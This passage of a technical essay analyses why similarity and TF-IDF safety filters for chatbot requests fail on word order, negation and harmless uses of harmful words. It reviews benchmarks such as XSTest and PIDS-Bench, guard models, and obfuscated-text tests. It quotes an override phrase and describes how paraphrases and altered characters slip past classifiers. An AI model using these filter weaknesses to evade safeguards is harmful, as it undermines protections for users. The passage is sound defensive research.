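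No threshold or classifier can separate two identical vectors, so the filter will always get exactly one of the two requests right. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) proves the equivalent result for models that match images with captions. If a caption's vector depends only on its word counts, the model can do no better than chance at choosing between "a red car and a blue dog" and "a blue car and a red dog", however good its image encoder is.

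### Counting word sequences

An operator can recover some of the word order by counting sequences of neighbouring words. The parent's question contains six two-word sequences: "how can", "can a", "a parent", "parent track", "track a" and "a stalker". The stalker's question has "stalker track" instead of "parent track" and shares the other five, so the cosine is 5/6, or 0.83. If the vector also includes single words, these add 9 to the numerator (4 for "a", which occurs twice, and 1 for each of the other five words). The squared length of each vector is then 9 + 6 = 15, so the cosine is 14/15, or 0.93. If the vector includes only three-word sequences, the questions share one of five, "how can a", and the cosine falls to 0.2.

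Longer sequences better separate the stalker's question from the parent's, but they match fewer paraphrases. The table uses raw counts to compare the stalker's question with the parent's question and with two rewordings of the stalker's.

| Request | Single words | Two-word | Single and two-word | Three-word | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How can a parent track a stalker? | 1 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.2 | Allow |
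| How could a stalker track a parent? | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Block |
| How would a stalker follow a parent? | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0 | Block |

In the first three columns of scores, the harmless question scores higher than both paraphrases. With three-word sequences, the harmless question scores below the paraphrase with "could", but the paraphrase with "follow" scores 0. No threshold on any of these columns classifies all three requests correctly.

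A linear classifier could do better, because the vectors now differ and it can give "stalker track" a positive weight. But it can learn that weight only if the sequence appears in its training data. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million two-word sequences and a trillion three-word ones, and most of them will never appear in a labelled dataset. Two-word and three-word sequences also miss connections between words that are further apart. In "How can a parent who feels unsafe track a stalker?", none of them contains both "parent" and "track", though CoCoTen's five-word window would just span them.

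### Long texts without word order

For some tasks, ignoring word order reduces performance surprisingly little. Landauer, Laham and colleagues (1997), in *How Well Can Passage Meaning be Derived without Using Word Order?*, compared LSA with people at grading essays. They asked 94 students to write about 250 words on the anatomy, function and purpose of the heart. Two professional readers scored each essay from 1 to 5 for how much the student knew, and the students took a 40-point short-answer test on the topic.

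The researchers built an LSA space from 27 encyclopedia articles and represented each essay by the average of its word vectors. To grade an essay, they found the ten most similar essays and averaged the readers' scores for those, weighted by cosine. They combined this with the length of the essay's vector, which they took as a measure of how much relevant information it contained. The resulting grades correlated at 0.77 with the readers' average, the same as the two readers with each other. LSA's grades correlated at 0.81 with the short-answer test, compared with 0.70 for the readers' grades. On 273 psychology essays, LSA's correlation with the average reader was 0.64, and the readers' correlation with each other was 0.65.

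Because these grades come partly from the readers' scores for other essays, the agreement with readers isn't fully independent. Landauer and colleagues also tried a method that avoids this, comparing each heart essay with a section of a biology textbook. The correlations fell only slightly, to 0.72 with the readers and 0.77 with the test.

This is good evidence that word order adds little when grading a long factual essay, but requests are much harder to judge without it. A 250-word essay makes perhaps twenty statements about one topic. If one of them reverses cause and effect, the right grade hardly changes, and students who know more tend to use more of the right vocabulary anyway. A request often contains a single statement, and reversing it can change whether the request is harmful.

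Landauer and colleagues accept that word order matters for facts such as "who bit whom", the kind of difference that separates the parent from the stalker. They give two sentences they describe as identical for LSA. In one, an office worker has a drinking problem, and in the other, a drunk manager hits a colleague with a bottle. (The two differ slightly in common words like "the" and "was", which the heart experiment's list of excluded words would presumably have removed.) They argue that such examples prove only that order sometimes matters, and show almost nothing about how much it matters in an average text.

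Recent language models can also use long texts whose words are out of order. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models were given problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, along with written reasoning whose words had been shuffled. They got between 62% and 90% right, compared with less than 3% when random words replaced the originals. However, the reasoning may state the answer, in which case the model only has to find it.

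### Same words, different meaning

The classic test for short texts is *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), a dataset built from Wikipedia sentences and questions on Quora, a question-and-answer site. Its creators wanted pairs like "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". An existing collection of 400,000 Quora question pairs had only about 1,000 with exactly the same words, and about 80% of those were paraphrases. This suggests that ordinary questions rarely differ only in word order. It also means that a model trained on the collection learns that questions with the same words nearly always have the same meaning.

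To make harder examples, the researchers swapped words of the same type within a sentence, such as two place names, and used a language model to keep only fluent results. Each swapped sentence contains the same words as its original, so their word-count cosine is 1. Most swaps changed the meaning, so the researchers added paraphrases by translating Wikipedia sentences into German and back. Five people judged whether the two sentences in each pair meant the same thing. The dataset has 108,463 pairs.

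The table shows accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs and on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions, with and without about 12,000 of the PAWS pairs in the training data. The last column gives results for models trained and tested on the Wikipedia pairs.

| Model | Ordinary pairs | PAWS, before | PAWS, after | Wikipedia PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words and two-word sequences | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% | 55.8% |
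| BiLSTM | 86.3% | 34.8% | 57.6% | 71.1% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% | 90.4% |

About 31% of the Quora-based pairs are paraphrases, so before the extra training all three models did little better than they would have by calling every pair a paraphrase. The training barely changed the results of the model based on single words and two-word sequences. That model scored 55.8% on the Wikipedia pairs, the same as if it had answered "not a paraphrase" every time.

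The BiLSTM, a network that reads each sentence in order and produces one vector for it, is the closest of the three to a sentence encoder in a filter. It scored only 57.6%, when rejecting every pair would score about 69%, but on Wikipedia it reached 80.8% after pre-training on a larger set of automatically labelled pairs. A single vector per sentence can therefore capture a good deal of word order if training requires it. BERT did best, but it reads both sentences together, so a filter that used it this way would have to run it once for every stored request it compared.

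Sequence counts also rank the flight examples wrongly. "Flights from New York to Florida" shares two of its five two-word sequences with the reversed trip, giving a cosine of 0.4, but only one with the paraphrase "Flights to Florida from NYC", for a cosine of 0.22.

### Order in sentence encoders

The proof for word counts doesn't apply to sentence encoders, because they take each token's position into account. Experiments confirm that their vectors change with word order. In *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026), shuffling all the words of a text reduced the cosine similarity between its averaged vector and the original's to about 0.73 for T5 and 0.72 for BERT. Shuffling blocks of eight words reduced it to about 0.9. The averaged vectors of GPT-2 and RoBERTa changed less, so the effect depends on the model. *ReverseEOL* (2026) improves embeddings by adding a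 vector for the reversed text, which contains information that the original's vector lacks.

Shuffling a text makes it mostly gibberish, whereas swapping "parent" and "stalker" leaves a normal question. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested swaps of this kind in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. They compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with several variants. In all four models, the swapped sentence "The author saved the lawyer" was closer to the original than either the passive "The author was saved by the lawyer", which means the same, or "The attorney rescued the writer", which uses near-synonyms. About 120 people who rated the same kinds of pairs judged the swapped sentences less similar to the originals than either paraphrase.

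If an encoder in a filter behaved like this, the parent's harmless question would score higher than a synonym paraphrase of the stalker's, as it does with word counts. But these four models had learned only to predict words, whereas developers usually train sentence encoders further on pairs of similar texts.

Two vectors can have a high cosine and still contain information about word order. Suppose an encoder gives the two tracking questions the vectors (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), where the second coordinate records who is tracking whom. Their cosine is 0.92, so almost any threshold treats them alike, but a classifier that uses only the second coordinate separates them perfectly. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, found a real case where cosine doesn't show what vectors have in common. In Electra, a relative of BERT, the average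 token vector and the vector of a special token for the whole sentence are almost at right angles, yet a network trained to detect a sentence's pattern of phrases from one could also do so from the other.

Those patterns differ in the number of phrases and in singular and plural, not in who does what. The evidence that sentence vectors capture roles is weaker. Denning and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell from two sentences' vectors whether the same person performed the action in both. Most were less than 60% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used one of BERT's attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on the others, reached 79%. BERT therefore captures the roles to a fair extent, but little of that information reaches the vectors in a form that a linear classifier can use.

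### Training an encoder to separate swaps

Encoders probably ignore such swaps largely because training seldom penalises them for it. A common method, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) describe in *SNCSE*, trains an encoder to place two versions of the same text close together and unrelated texts far apart. Unrelated texts share few words, so the encoder can do well by measuring word overlap. According to Lo, if a share π of the training comparisons involve texts with the same words in a different order, attending to the order can reduce the average loss by at most about π log 2. With one such comparison in 1,000, the reduction is at most about 0.0007, compared with a loss of 0.69 from guessing on every comparison.

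Separating swaps also conflicts with keeping paraphrases close. If both tracking questions have a cosine of at least 1 − δ with some neutral vector, such as one for a plain list of their words, Lo's bound implies that their cosine with each other is at least 1 − 4δ. For a δ of 0.05, that minimum is 0.8. But Lo found that the text encoders of 18 image–caption models placed swapped captions only 25% to 35% as far apart as the bound allows. At least for those models, the obstacle seems to be training rather than geometry.

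Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, based on earlier theory and their own experiments. They trained four text encoders for search, once on ordinary questions and answers and once with about 24,000 added examples of sentences whose meaning changes after a small edit. The added examples lowered a standard measure of search quality by 8% to 9% for three encoders and by 40% for the fourth. The encoders trained with these examples also separated role and order swaps less clearly than other edits, such as changes to where something is.

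The experiment may overstate the conflict. A typical training run took only about four minutes. Each added example also paired a sentence with itself as the correct match, so these examples trained the encoder to separate a sentence from its edited versions but not to keep it close to its paraphrases. Training on both edited versions and paraphrases might do less damage.

Ralev and colleagues recommend leaving the embedding unchanged and adding a second check for close matches, which compares the two texts token by token. One popular way to combine these comparisons is to take each token's highest cosine with any token in the other text and average the results. Every word in the tracking questions has a match, and in tests this method gave edited sentences nearly the same score as identical ones. A small neural network that used the whole table of token cosines, including their positions,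 gave the edited sentences much lower scores. The test sentences came from the same collection as the network's training examples, so real requests may be harder.

In a filter, such a check could release the parent's question after the embedding had flagged it. But the network is trained to recognise whether two texts mean the same thing, not whether a request is harmful, so if the store contained only the wallet question, the check might also release "How do I steal a bike?"

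## Negation and harmless uses of harmful words

"Do not tell me how to steal a wallet" and "How do I stop someone stealing my wallet?" are both about theft, but neither asks for help committing it. A similarity score mostly measures whether two texts share a topic. It is a weak indicator of whether the user wants an act done, prevented, explained or left alone, and that usually determines whether the request should be blocked.

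### The weight of "not"

Suppose a stored request has five content words, each with a weight of 1, and a new request has the same five words plus "not" with a weight of *w*. The dot product of the two vectors is 5, so their cosine is

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{5+w^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{5}{5+w^2}}$$

If "not" is added to a request with five content words and has the same weight as each of them, the cosine between the two versions is √(5/6), or about 0.91. But TF-IDF and entropy weighting both give "not" a low weight because it is very common, and with a weight of 0.1 the cosine is 0.999. If the filter deletes "not" as a stop word, the cosine is exactly 1. The word also has less effect in longer requests. With twenty content words, the cosine is 0.98 even when "not" has full weight.

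Raising the weight of "not" doesn't solve the problem. A weight of 3 would bring the cosine down to 0.598, just under a threshold of 0.6. But two requests with five content words each, none of them shared, would then have a cosine of 9/14, or 0.64, because both contain "not". A bag of words also doesn't record what "not" applies to, so a classifier that learned to treat "not" as a sign of harmlessness would wrongly count it as evidence that "How do I steal a wallet and not get caught?" is harmless.

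Suppose that "not", "tell", "me" and "to" each occur in 5,000 of the 10,000 requests in the invented log. The TF-IDF similarity between "Do not tell me how to steal a wallet" and the stored question "How do I steal a wallet?" is then 0.98. LSA does no better with the toy corpus. The only words from this request that appear in that corpus are "steal" and "wallet", so the cosine is 1.

The prevention question has a TF-IDF similarity of only 0.31 to the stored question if "stealing" occurs in 10 requests, "stop" in 1,000 and the other new words in 5,000 each. The similarity is this low because the filter counts "steal" and "stealing" as unrelated words. The harmful request "What is the best way of stealing a wallet?" gets 0.29 for the same reason. Reducing words to their stems helps catch such requests, but it also raises the prevention question's similarity to about 0.95.

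### Negated sentences in modern encoders

Sentence encoders read "not" in context, so they could in principle do much better. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested eight encoders trained for a wide range of tasks and two older sentence encoders. The test used pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Cao negated the first sentence of each pair with an automatic tool from *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023). The encoder should place the original sentence closer to a paraphrase than to its own negation.

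One sentence in the data is "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". People rated its similarity to the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 0.96. Cao compared nine encoders, and eight gave the original sentence a higher cosine similarity to its negation than to the paraphrase. For instance, gte-base-en-v1.5 gave 0.94 for the negation and 0.82 for the paraphrase. The ninth encoder gave 0.95 for both.

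The encoders place a sentence about as close to its negation as to a sentence that people would call roughly equivalent. Across the whole dataset, when people had rated the similarity of the two original sentences below 0.2, the first sentence was closer to its own negation than to the other sentence in 99% of cases. That is reasonable, since a negated sentence at least shares the topic. When the rating was between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer about half the time.

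For pairs rated above 0.8, the eight newer encoders placed the paraphrase closer than the negation 77% of the time on average. all-mpnet-base-v2, the encoder in the filter of Pingua et al., did so 71% of the time, so its cosine ranked the opposite statement above the paraphrase for more than a quarter of these sentences. Ranking candidates is also easier than a filter's task, as with the synonym questions for LSA. However, Cao's data consists mainly of statements, and an encoder may respond differently to an instruction such as "do not tell me".

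The rating scale offers a partial explanation. It measures how far two texts share a topic and its details, and according to Cao it does not treat negation separately. Encoders may therefore score well against such ratings even if they barely distinguish "the horse is white" from "the horse is not white".

### Changing the weights or the encoder

Cao corrects the problem without retraining the encoder. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so it is possible to calculate how much each coordinate helps to separate paraphrases from negations. For a text *T*, its paraphrase *P* and its negation *N*, the contribution of coordinate *k* is

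$$v^k = \frac{T_kP_k}{\lVert T\rVert\,\lVert P\rVert} - \frac{T_kN_k}{\lVert T\rVert\,\lVert N\rVert}$$

Cao averages these contributions over a training set, divides them by the largest average to get $\bar v^k$, and gives each coordinate the weight

$$w^k = \frac{e^{a\bar v^k}}{\sum_i e^{a\bar v^i}}$$

where *a* controls how strongly the weights favour useful coordinates. The filter multiplies every vector by these weights before it computes a cosine.

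Suppose an encoder had only three coordinates, for topic, wording and negation. A text at (1, 0.4, 0.2) has a paraphrase at (1, 0, 0.2) and a negation at (1, 0.4, −0.2). Its cosine similarity is 0.931 with the paraphrase and 0.933 with the negation, because the shared wording slightly outweighs the opposite meaning. With *a* = 2, the weights are 0.45 for topic, 0.002 for wording and 0.55 for negation. The similarity then rises to almost 1 for the paraphrase and falls to 0.88 for the negation. Most of this improvement comes from the lower weight on wording.

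Reweighting raised the average accuracy of the eight encoders on the sentences with simple negations from 77.3% to 81.9%, but lowered the correlation with the human ratings by about one percentage point. Cao then used a harder test, SemAntoNeg, in which the encoder has to find the right paraphrase among three sentences that combine negations with antonyms. Guessing would get 33% right. The newer encoders averaged 59%, and the two older ones were at chance. Weights learned from the simple negations added only 2.4 points for the newer encoders, but weights learned from 200 examples of the harder kind added 14.5. The best encoder in the study, built on a language model with seven billion parameters, improved from 82% to 87%.

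The method takes little compute, but the operator apparently needs examples of the kinds of negation that users write. Cao recommends using the new weights only for tasks where negation matters and the original vectors for everything else. The operator of a filter can't know in advance which requests will depend on a negation. The filter could score each request both ways and block it only if both scores are high, but Cao didn't test this.

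Retraining the encoder has a larger effect but also larger drawbacks. Anschütz and colleagues assembled CANNOT, a dataset of 68,780 sentence pairs, half of them paraphrases and half negations. Most of the negations come from claims in Wikipedia and their refutations. They combined CANNOT with a smaller set of rated machine translations and fine-tuned all-mpnet-base-v2 on both to produce NegMPNet. This training moved the embeddings of sentences away from those of their negations and towards those of their paraphrases.

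After training on negation, the encoder's sensitivity to negation rose from 0.14 to 0.65 on a test set of translations with deliberate errors, where an unrelated translation scores about 1. Its sensitivity to antonyms rose from 0.07 to 0.24, but its sensitivity to shuffled words barely changed, from 0.20 to 0.21. Training an encoder on negation therefore doesn't appear to help with word order.

Anschütz and colleagues also ran NegMPNet on a broad benchmark of embedding tasks, where its average score fell from 58.8 to 57.2. They conclude that the training did not harm the general quality of the embedding. That conclusion is too favourable for a similarity filter, because finding the stored prompt closest to a request is a search task, and the search score fell from 43.1 to 36.1. The classification score rose from 65.1 to 70.8, so NegMPNet may suit a filter with a trained classifier better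 than one that looks up similar prompts.

A negated sentence can still be harmful. "I do not know how to steal a wallet" is the negation of "I know how to steal a wallet", but as a message to a chatbot it looks more like a request for help. If an encoder moves every negation away from the stored requests, the filter could miss this message.

### Information that cosine leaves unused

These failures could mean that the vectors contain little information about negation, or that they contain it but cosine similarity uses it poorly. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Similarity Is Not Logic*. They studied CLIP, a pair of encoders that places images and their captions in one space so that a text query can find matching images.

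CLIP recognises objects well. For a query such as "an umbrella", an image with the object outranks one without it 88% of the time. For "no umbrella", the image without the object should rank higher, but it does so only 11% of the time. The rankings for the two queries have a correlation of 0.94, so adding "no" barely changes them.

To find out whether the text vector contains the negation at all, Alshehri and colleagues split it into two parts:

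$$\mathbf{t} = \mathbf{t}_{\text{concept}} + \mathbf{t}_{\text{rest}}$$

The first part is what the vector for the plain object accounts for, and the second is the remainder. An image's score is the sum of its dot products with the two parts. Suppose the first part gives 0.30 to an image with an umbrella and 0.10 to one without, while the second gives −0.02 and 0.02. The totals are 0.28 and 0.12, so the image with the umbrella wrongly ranks first, even though the second part favors the one without. Multiplying the second part by ten would reverse the order, with totals of 0.10 and 0.30.

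For simple negations, CLIP's vectors similarly contained information that went unused. The second part alone ranked images correctly 68% of the time, and strengthening it raised the success rate of the whole vector from 12% to about 66%. But for queries of the form "neither A nor B", the second part was right only 17% of the time, so strengthening it couldn't help.

Fine-tuning helped little. Five versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned on negation or caption structure ranked images correctly for "no X" only 9% to 19% of the time. Alshehri and colleagues reached 89% by handling the negation outside the encoder. They estimate the probability *p* that the object is present and use 1 − *p* as the score.

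A filter could borrow the idea by using similarity to detect that a request concerns theft, and a separate step to decide whether the user is asking for help with it. The second step would be much harder than in the image experiments, which involve one or two visible objects and a query whose logical structure is already known. In "Do not tell me how to steal a wallet", the negation applies to the telling, not the theft. A rule that reversed the score at every "not" would also approve a request for how to steal a wallet and not get caught. A request filter also compares text with other text, whereas CLIP compares text with images.

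Cao's experiment is better evidence for text encoders. Reweighting a vector's coordinates adds no information, yet it raised accuracy on the harder test by about 15 points. The vectors must therefore have already contained a good deal of information about negation that ordinary cosine underused. The remaining errors, about a quarter of the answers, could occur because the vectors lack the necessary information or because reweighting can't extract it.

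### Quotation, education and double meanings

Many harmless requests about harmful topics contain no negation. The table compares some of these requests, and two harmful ones, with the stored question "How do I steal a wallet?" The assumed frequencies are 100 of the 10,000 logged requests for "crime" and for "base", and 5,000 for each of the other new words in the harmless requests.

| Request | TF-IDF similarity | Right verdict |
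|---|---|---|
| He asked me, "How do I steal a wallet?" What do I say? | 0.98 | Allow |
| Is it a crime to steal a wallet? | 0.86 | Allow |
| How do I steal a base? | 0.70 | Allow |
| How do I steal a purse? | 0.70 | Block |
| What is the way to swipe a billfold? | 0.01 | Block |

The quotation gets the highest score because it contains the stored request word for word. A question about the law comes next. The baseball question ties with the question about stealing a purse because "base" and "purse" are equally rare in this log. Any threshold that blocks either harmful request also blocks all three harmless ones.

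The baseball question should be the easiest of these for a sentence encoder, because the words around "steal" make its meaning clear. The quotation and the legal question use "steal" in its criminal sense, so the context has to show what the user wants.

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, train a small encoder with two classifiers. One labels the prompt as safe or unsafe, and the other marks the words that justify the label. The second should mark "kill" as unsafe when the target is a person and as safe when the target is a computer process.

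During training, a mistake on a word can carry an extra penalty that depends on how one-sided the word's use is:

$$\delta = \frac{|c_{\text{safe}} - c_{\text{unsafe}}|}{c_{\text{safe}} + c_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{safe}}$ and $c_{\text{unsafe}}$ count the word's safe and unsafe uses in the training data. (The paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) If "kill" is unsafe in 90 cases and safe in 10, δ is 0.8, and a confident mistake on an unsafe use receives up to 1.8 times the normal penalty. For the rare safe uses, Islam and Surdeanu set δ to zero, so the word's usual meaning adds nothing to the normal penalty. The encoder still has to learn these safe uses from however many examples the data contains.

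### Tests built from harmless prompts

A test set of obviously harmful and obviously harmless requests won't reveal this kind of over-blocking, so evaluators write harmless texts that look harmful. HateCheck (Röttger et al., 2021) includes such texts to test hate speech detectors. It groups its short test cases by the ability each one tests. Some cases negate a hateful statement, and others quote one to condemn it.

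XSTest, also led by Röttger, applies the idea to chat models. It has 250 safe prompts that a model might wrongly refuse, including some that use words with double meanings. It also has 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, since a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) applies a similar test to detectors of prompt injection. Detecting these attacks is a different task from recognising harmful requests, but vocabulary causes the same problem, because people who ask about the attacks use the same words as attackers. The benchmark includes 1,472 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and related topics. Shire and Kim took 872 from public collections, mostly real conversations with chatbots, and selected them by topic, regardless of whether any detector flagged them. The other 600 were written for the benchmark. A second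 person relabelled a sample of 200 prompts without seeing the first labels, and the two labellers disagreed about whether a prompt was harmless in only one case.

They trained three detectors on about 27,000 prompts and tested four existing ones as supplied. The first detector in the table is a linear classifier on TF-IDF vectors of single words and two-word sequences, and the next two are fine-tuned models from the BERT family. The F1 column shows scores on ordinary test prompts, and the last two columns show the share of difficult harmless prompts that each detector flagged.

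| Detector | F1 | Public prompts flagged | Written prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, linear classifier | 0.97 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.98 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.99 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| ProtectAI | 0.90 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.80 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.54 | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 0.57 | 23.7% | 9.7% |

On ordinary harmless prompts, the three trained detectors had false positive rates between 1.2% and 5.1%. Their near-perfect F1 scores don't reflect their serious weakness on the deliberately difficult prompts in the table. The table's rates apply to those difficult prompts, so they don't predict how many requests an operator would wrongly block in normal use. A help desk for software developers would presumably see many more difficult prompts of this kind than a recipe service.

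The last two detectors flag fewer harmless prompts than most of the others, but they catch fewer than half of the ordinary attacks. ProtectAI's model is the exception, flagging only 8.3% of the public prompts while catching 86% of ordinary attacks, so training a detector on injections doesn't necessarily make it block a third or more of these prompts. It does much worse on the written prompts, unlike the TF-IDF classifier, which does better on them.

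The TF-IDF classifier's word weights help explain why it flags harmless prompts. The words that count most towards an attack include "tool", "internal", "disregard", "system", "guidelines" and "instructions". Terms for overriding instructions occur in 198 of the 872 public prompts (22.7%), all of them harmless. The classifier gives a probability of attack of 0.717 to a question about why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky in a legal research tool, and 0.850 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists attacks. Both scores exceed its threshold of 0.518, which was chosen on separate validation prompts, so it would block both users even though they are trying to prevent attacks.

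Even hand-written patterns have this problem. Shire and Kim wrote a simple detector that looks for phrases typical of attacks. It caught only 3.5% of ordinary attacks but flagged 22.9% of the difficult harmless prompts. On these prompts, the phrases were much more common in discussions of attacks than in actual attacks.

Changing the threshold doesn't fix the trained detectors' high false positive rates. In one training run, DeBERTa-v3 assigned an attack probability of at least 0.9 to 32% of the difficult harmless prompts, so these mistakes weren't borderline cases. Shire and Kim tried every threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher. The lowest average false positive rate on the public prompts was 22.6% for DeBERTa-v3, 24.1% for the TF-IDF classifier and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

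Structure matters as well as vocabulary. Among the public prompts, DeBERTa-v3 flagged 59% of those with an instruction-like structure, such as "act as a", and 25% of the rest. Formal language can also cause false positives. The TF-IDF classifier flagged 25% of harmless texts from the European Court of Human Rights but no harmless medical texts, though neither set was chosen for its resemblance to attacks.

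### Training on pairs with opposite intent

The obvious remedy is to train on harmless prompts that contain suspicious words. Shire and Kim added 419 of them to the training data and retrained the two neural detectors. The share of written test prompts that DeBERTa-v3 flagged fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, but the share of public prompts hardly changed, from 31.4% to 31.0%. For DistilBERT, the rate fell from 48.4% to 1.2% on the written prompts and from 46.1% to 39.0% on the public ones. DistilBERT's drop on the public prompts could be chance, because it varied a lot between training runs.

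The added prompts resembled the written test prompts, which probably explains the difference. Adding 100, 200 or 300 prompts instead of 419 made no consistent difference on the public prompts. Shire and Kim didn't try adding prompts from real conversations, which might work better. An operator who writes both the added training prompts and the test prompts could easily conclude that over-blocking had disappeared when most real users would notice no change.

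A more systematic version of the remedy pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic and in much the same words. For a linear classifier, the benefit follows from the algebra. If **x** is the harmful prompt and **x′** the harmless one, the difference between their scores is

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}')$$

A classifier that uses word counts can separate the two prompts in a pair only by the words whose counts differ. After stemming, "How do I steal a wallet?" and "How do I stop someone stealing my wallet?" differ in "a" on one side and "stop", "someone" and "my" on the other. The classifier can't use "steal" to separate them, but it may instead learn the shortcut that "stop" means harmless, and then it would let through "How do I stop someone noticing while I steal a wallet?" An encoder that represents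 words in context is more likely to learn the difference in purpose.

A similarity filter can use pairs of harmful and harmless requests without a classifier if the operator stores both members of each pair and compares new requests with them. Suppose "thief" occurs in 100 logged requests and the filter uses stems. "How do I stop a thief stealing my purse?" then has a TF-IDF similarity of 0.63 to the stored prevention question and 0.60 to the stored theft question, so the correct match is closer by only 0.03. Fine-tuning an encoder to push the two members of each pair apart, as Qiu and Li do with harmful and harmless texts in general, should widen such gaps.

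*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a guard model built around such pairs. The developers first wrote policies with 2,940 narrow subcategories of harmful and harmless requests. For each harmful subcategory, a language model wrote a harmful prompt and a harmless counterpart that keeps the topic and as much of the sensitive vocabulary as possible. Each counterpart has one of nine kinds of legitimate purpose, such as legal, historical, journalistic, or detection and enforcement. A counterpart for arson, for example, might ask how investigators recognise that someone used an accelerant.

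The developers also tried to prevent models from inferring the label from other clues. They based the style of the prompts on real ones and added role-play and formatting to both harmful and harmless prompts. They kept both members of a pair in the same part of the data, since a model trained on one and tested on the other might recognise the topic. The finished dataset has about 1.26 million prompts, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful category, and 17% are ordinary harmless requests.

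At first the developers translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, so the classifier learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. To correct this, the developers also translated the harmless counterparts.

The developers report that their smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 90.9% across seven public benchmarks, with a false positive rate of 4.3% and a false negative rate of 9.5%. Its average F1 was the highest of the open guard models in their comparison, some of which were over 30 times larger. A version with 4 billion parameters reached an F1 of 92.0% and a false positive rate of 3.5%. These results are good, but they don't show how much the pairs contributed, because the system was also trained on multilingual data and about a million other prompts.

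The tests also weren't entirely independent of the training. The developers took style examples and difficult prompts from the training portions of WildGuard, ToxicChat and both versions of Aegis, and tested the models on the test portions of the same datasets. Their sources also include about 21,000 records from XSTest, which originally had only 450 prompts, so most of these are presumably variants. A high score on XSTest would therefore be weak evidence of how *HaloGuard 1.0* treats unfamiliar harmless prompts. Given Shire and Kim's experience with written prompts, the most informative test would use harmless requests from real users who happened to mention a harmful topic.

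## Word-count filters compared with trained classifiers

A word-count filter usually passes its TF-IDF vectors to a classifier that, much like a guard model, learns from labelled prompts. This classifier receives only word frequencies, so it must learn a weight for each word from those prompts. A pretrained network provides representations that already reflect how words are used in context across a large amount of other text. Several recent studies measure the benefit of this pretraining, using plain TF-IDF without LSA compression for the comparison.

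### Nine collections and three tests

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, made the most detailed comparison. They combined nine public collections into 43,523 distinct prompts, 55% of them harmful, and set up three tests.

- **Familiar sources:** They shuffled all nine collections together and held back 15% of the prompts for testing.
- **Unseen sources:** They trained on Jailbreak Classification, GPT-Fuzzer, InTheWild and JailBreakV-28K, and tested on RedTeam-2K, AdvBench, JBB Behaviors, HarmBench and StrongReject. The training collections contain many long jailbreak templates, while the test collections mostly list plain harmful requests.
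- **Obfuscated text:** They altered characters in the prompts from the familiar-source test by adding typing errors, look-alike symbols and invisible characters.

The word-count classifiers were SVMs, a random forest and LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. They used TF-IDF weights for single words and two-word sequences, for sequences of three to five characters, or for both, plus eight simple measures such as prompt length and the share of capital letters. The neural classifiers were DeBERTa-v3, from the BERT family; Gemma-2B, an open language model from Google; and Mamba-130M, a small network that reads a text in order and updates a fixed-size summary as it reads. The table gives their F1 scores and, for comparison, the score of a filter that flags every prompt.

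| Classifier | Familiar sources | Unseen sources | Obfuscated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, words | 0.964 | 0.424 | 0.910 |
| SVM, characters | 0.959 | 0.388 | 0.933 |
| Random forest | 0.960 | 0.114 | 0.939 |
| LightGBM | 0.968 | 0.412 | 0.948 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.963 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.974 | 0.795 | 0.687 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.927 |
| Flag everything | 0.697 | 0.985 | 0.697 |

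On familiar sources, the best word-count classifier comes within 0.006 of the best neural one, but the test is easy. Majhi and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier on only the ten most informative words and word pairs, and it reached an F1 of 0.784. With 100 it reached 0.896, and with 20,000 it reached 0.962. Vocabulary alone nearly determines the label in these collections, which leaves a contextual model little room to do better.

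### What the cheaper filter saves

Majhi and colleagues estimated costs from the time each classifier takes for one prompt and the rental price of a suitable machine.

| Classifier | Time per prompt | Cost per million prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, words | 3.4 ms | $0.17 |
| LightGBM | 49.4 ms | $2.77 |
| Mamba-130M | 24.3 ms | $6.80 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 27.5 ms | $7.68 |
| Gemma-2B | 48.5 ms | $13.54 |

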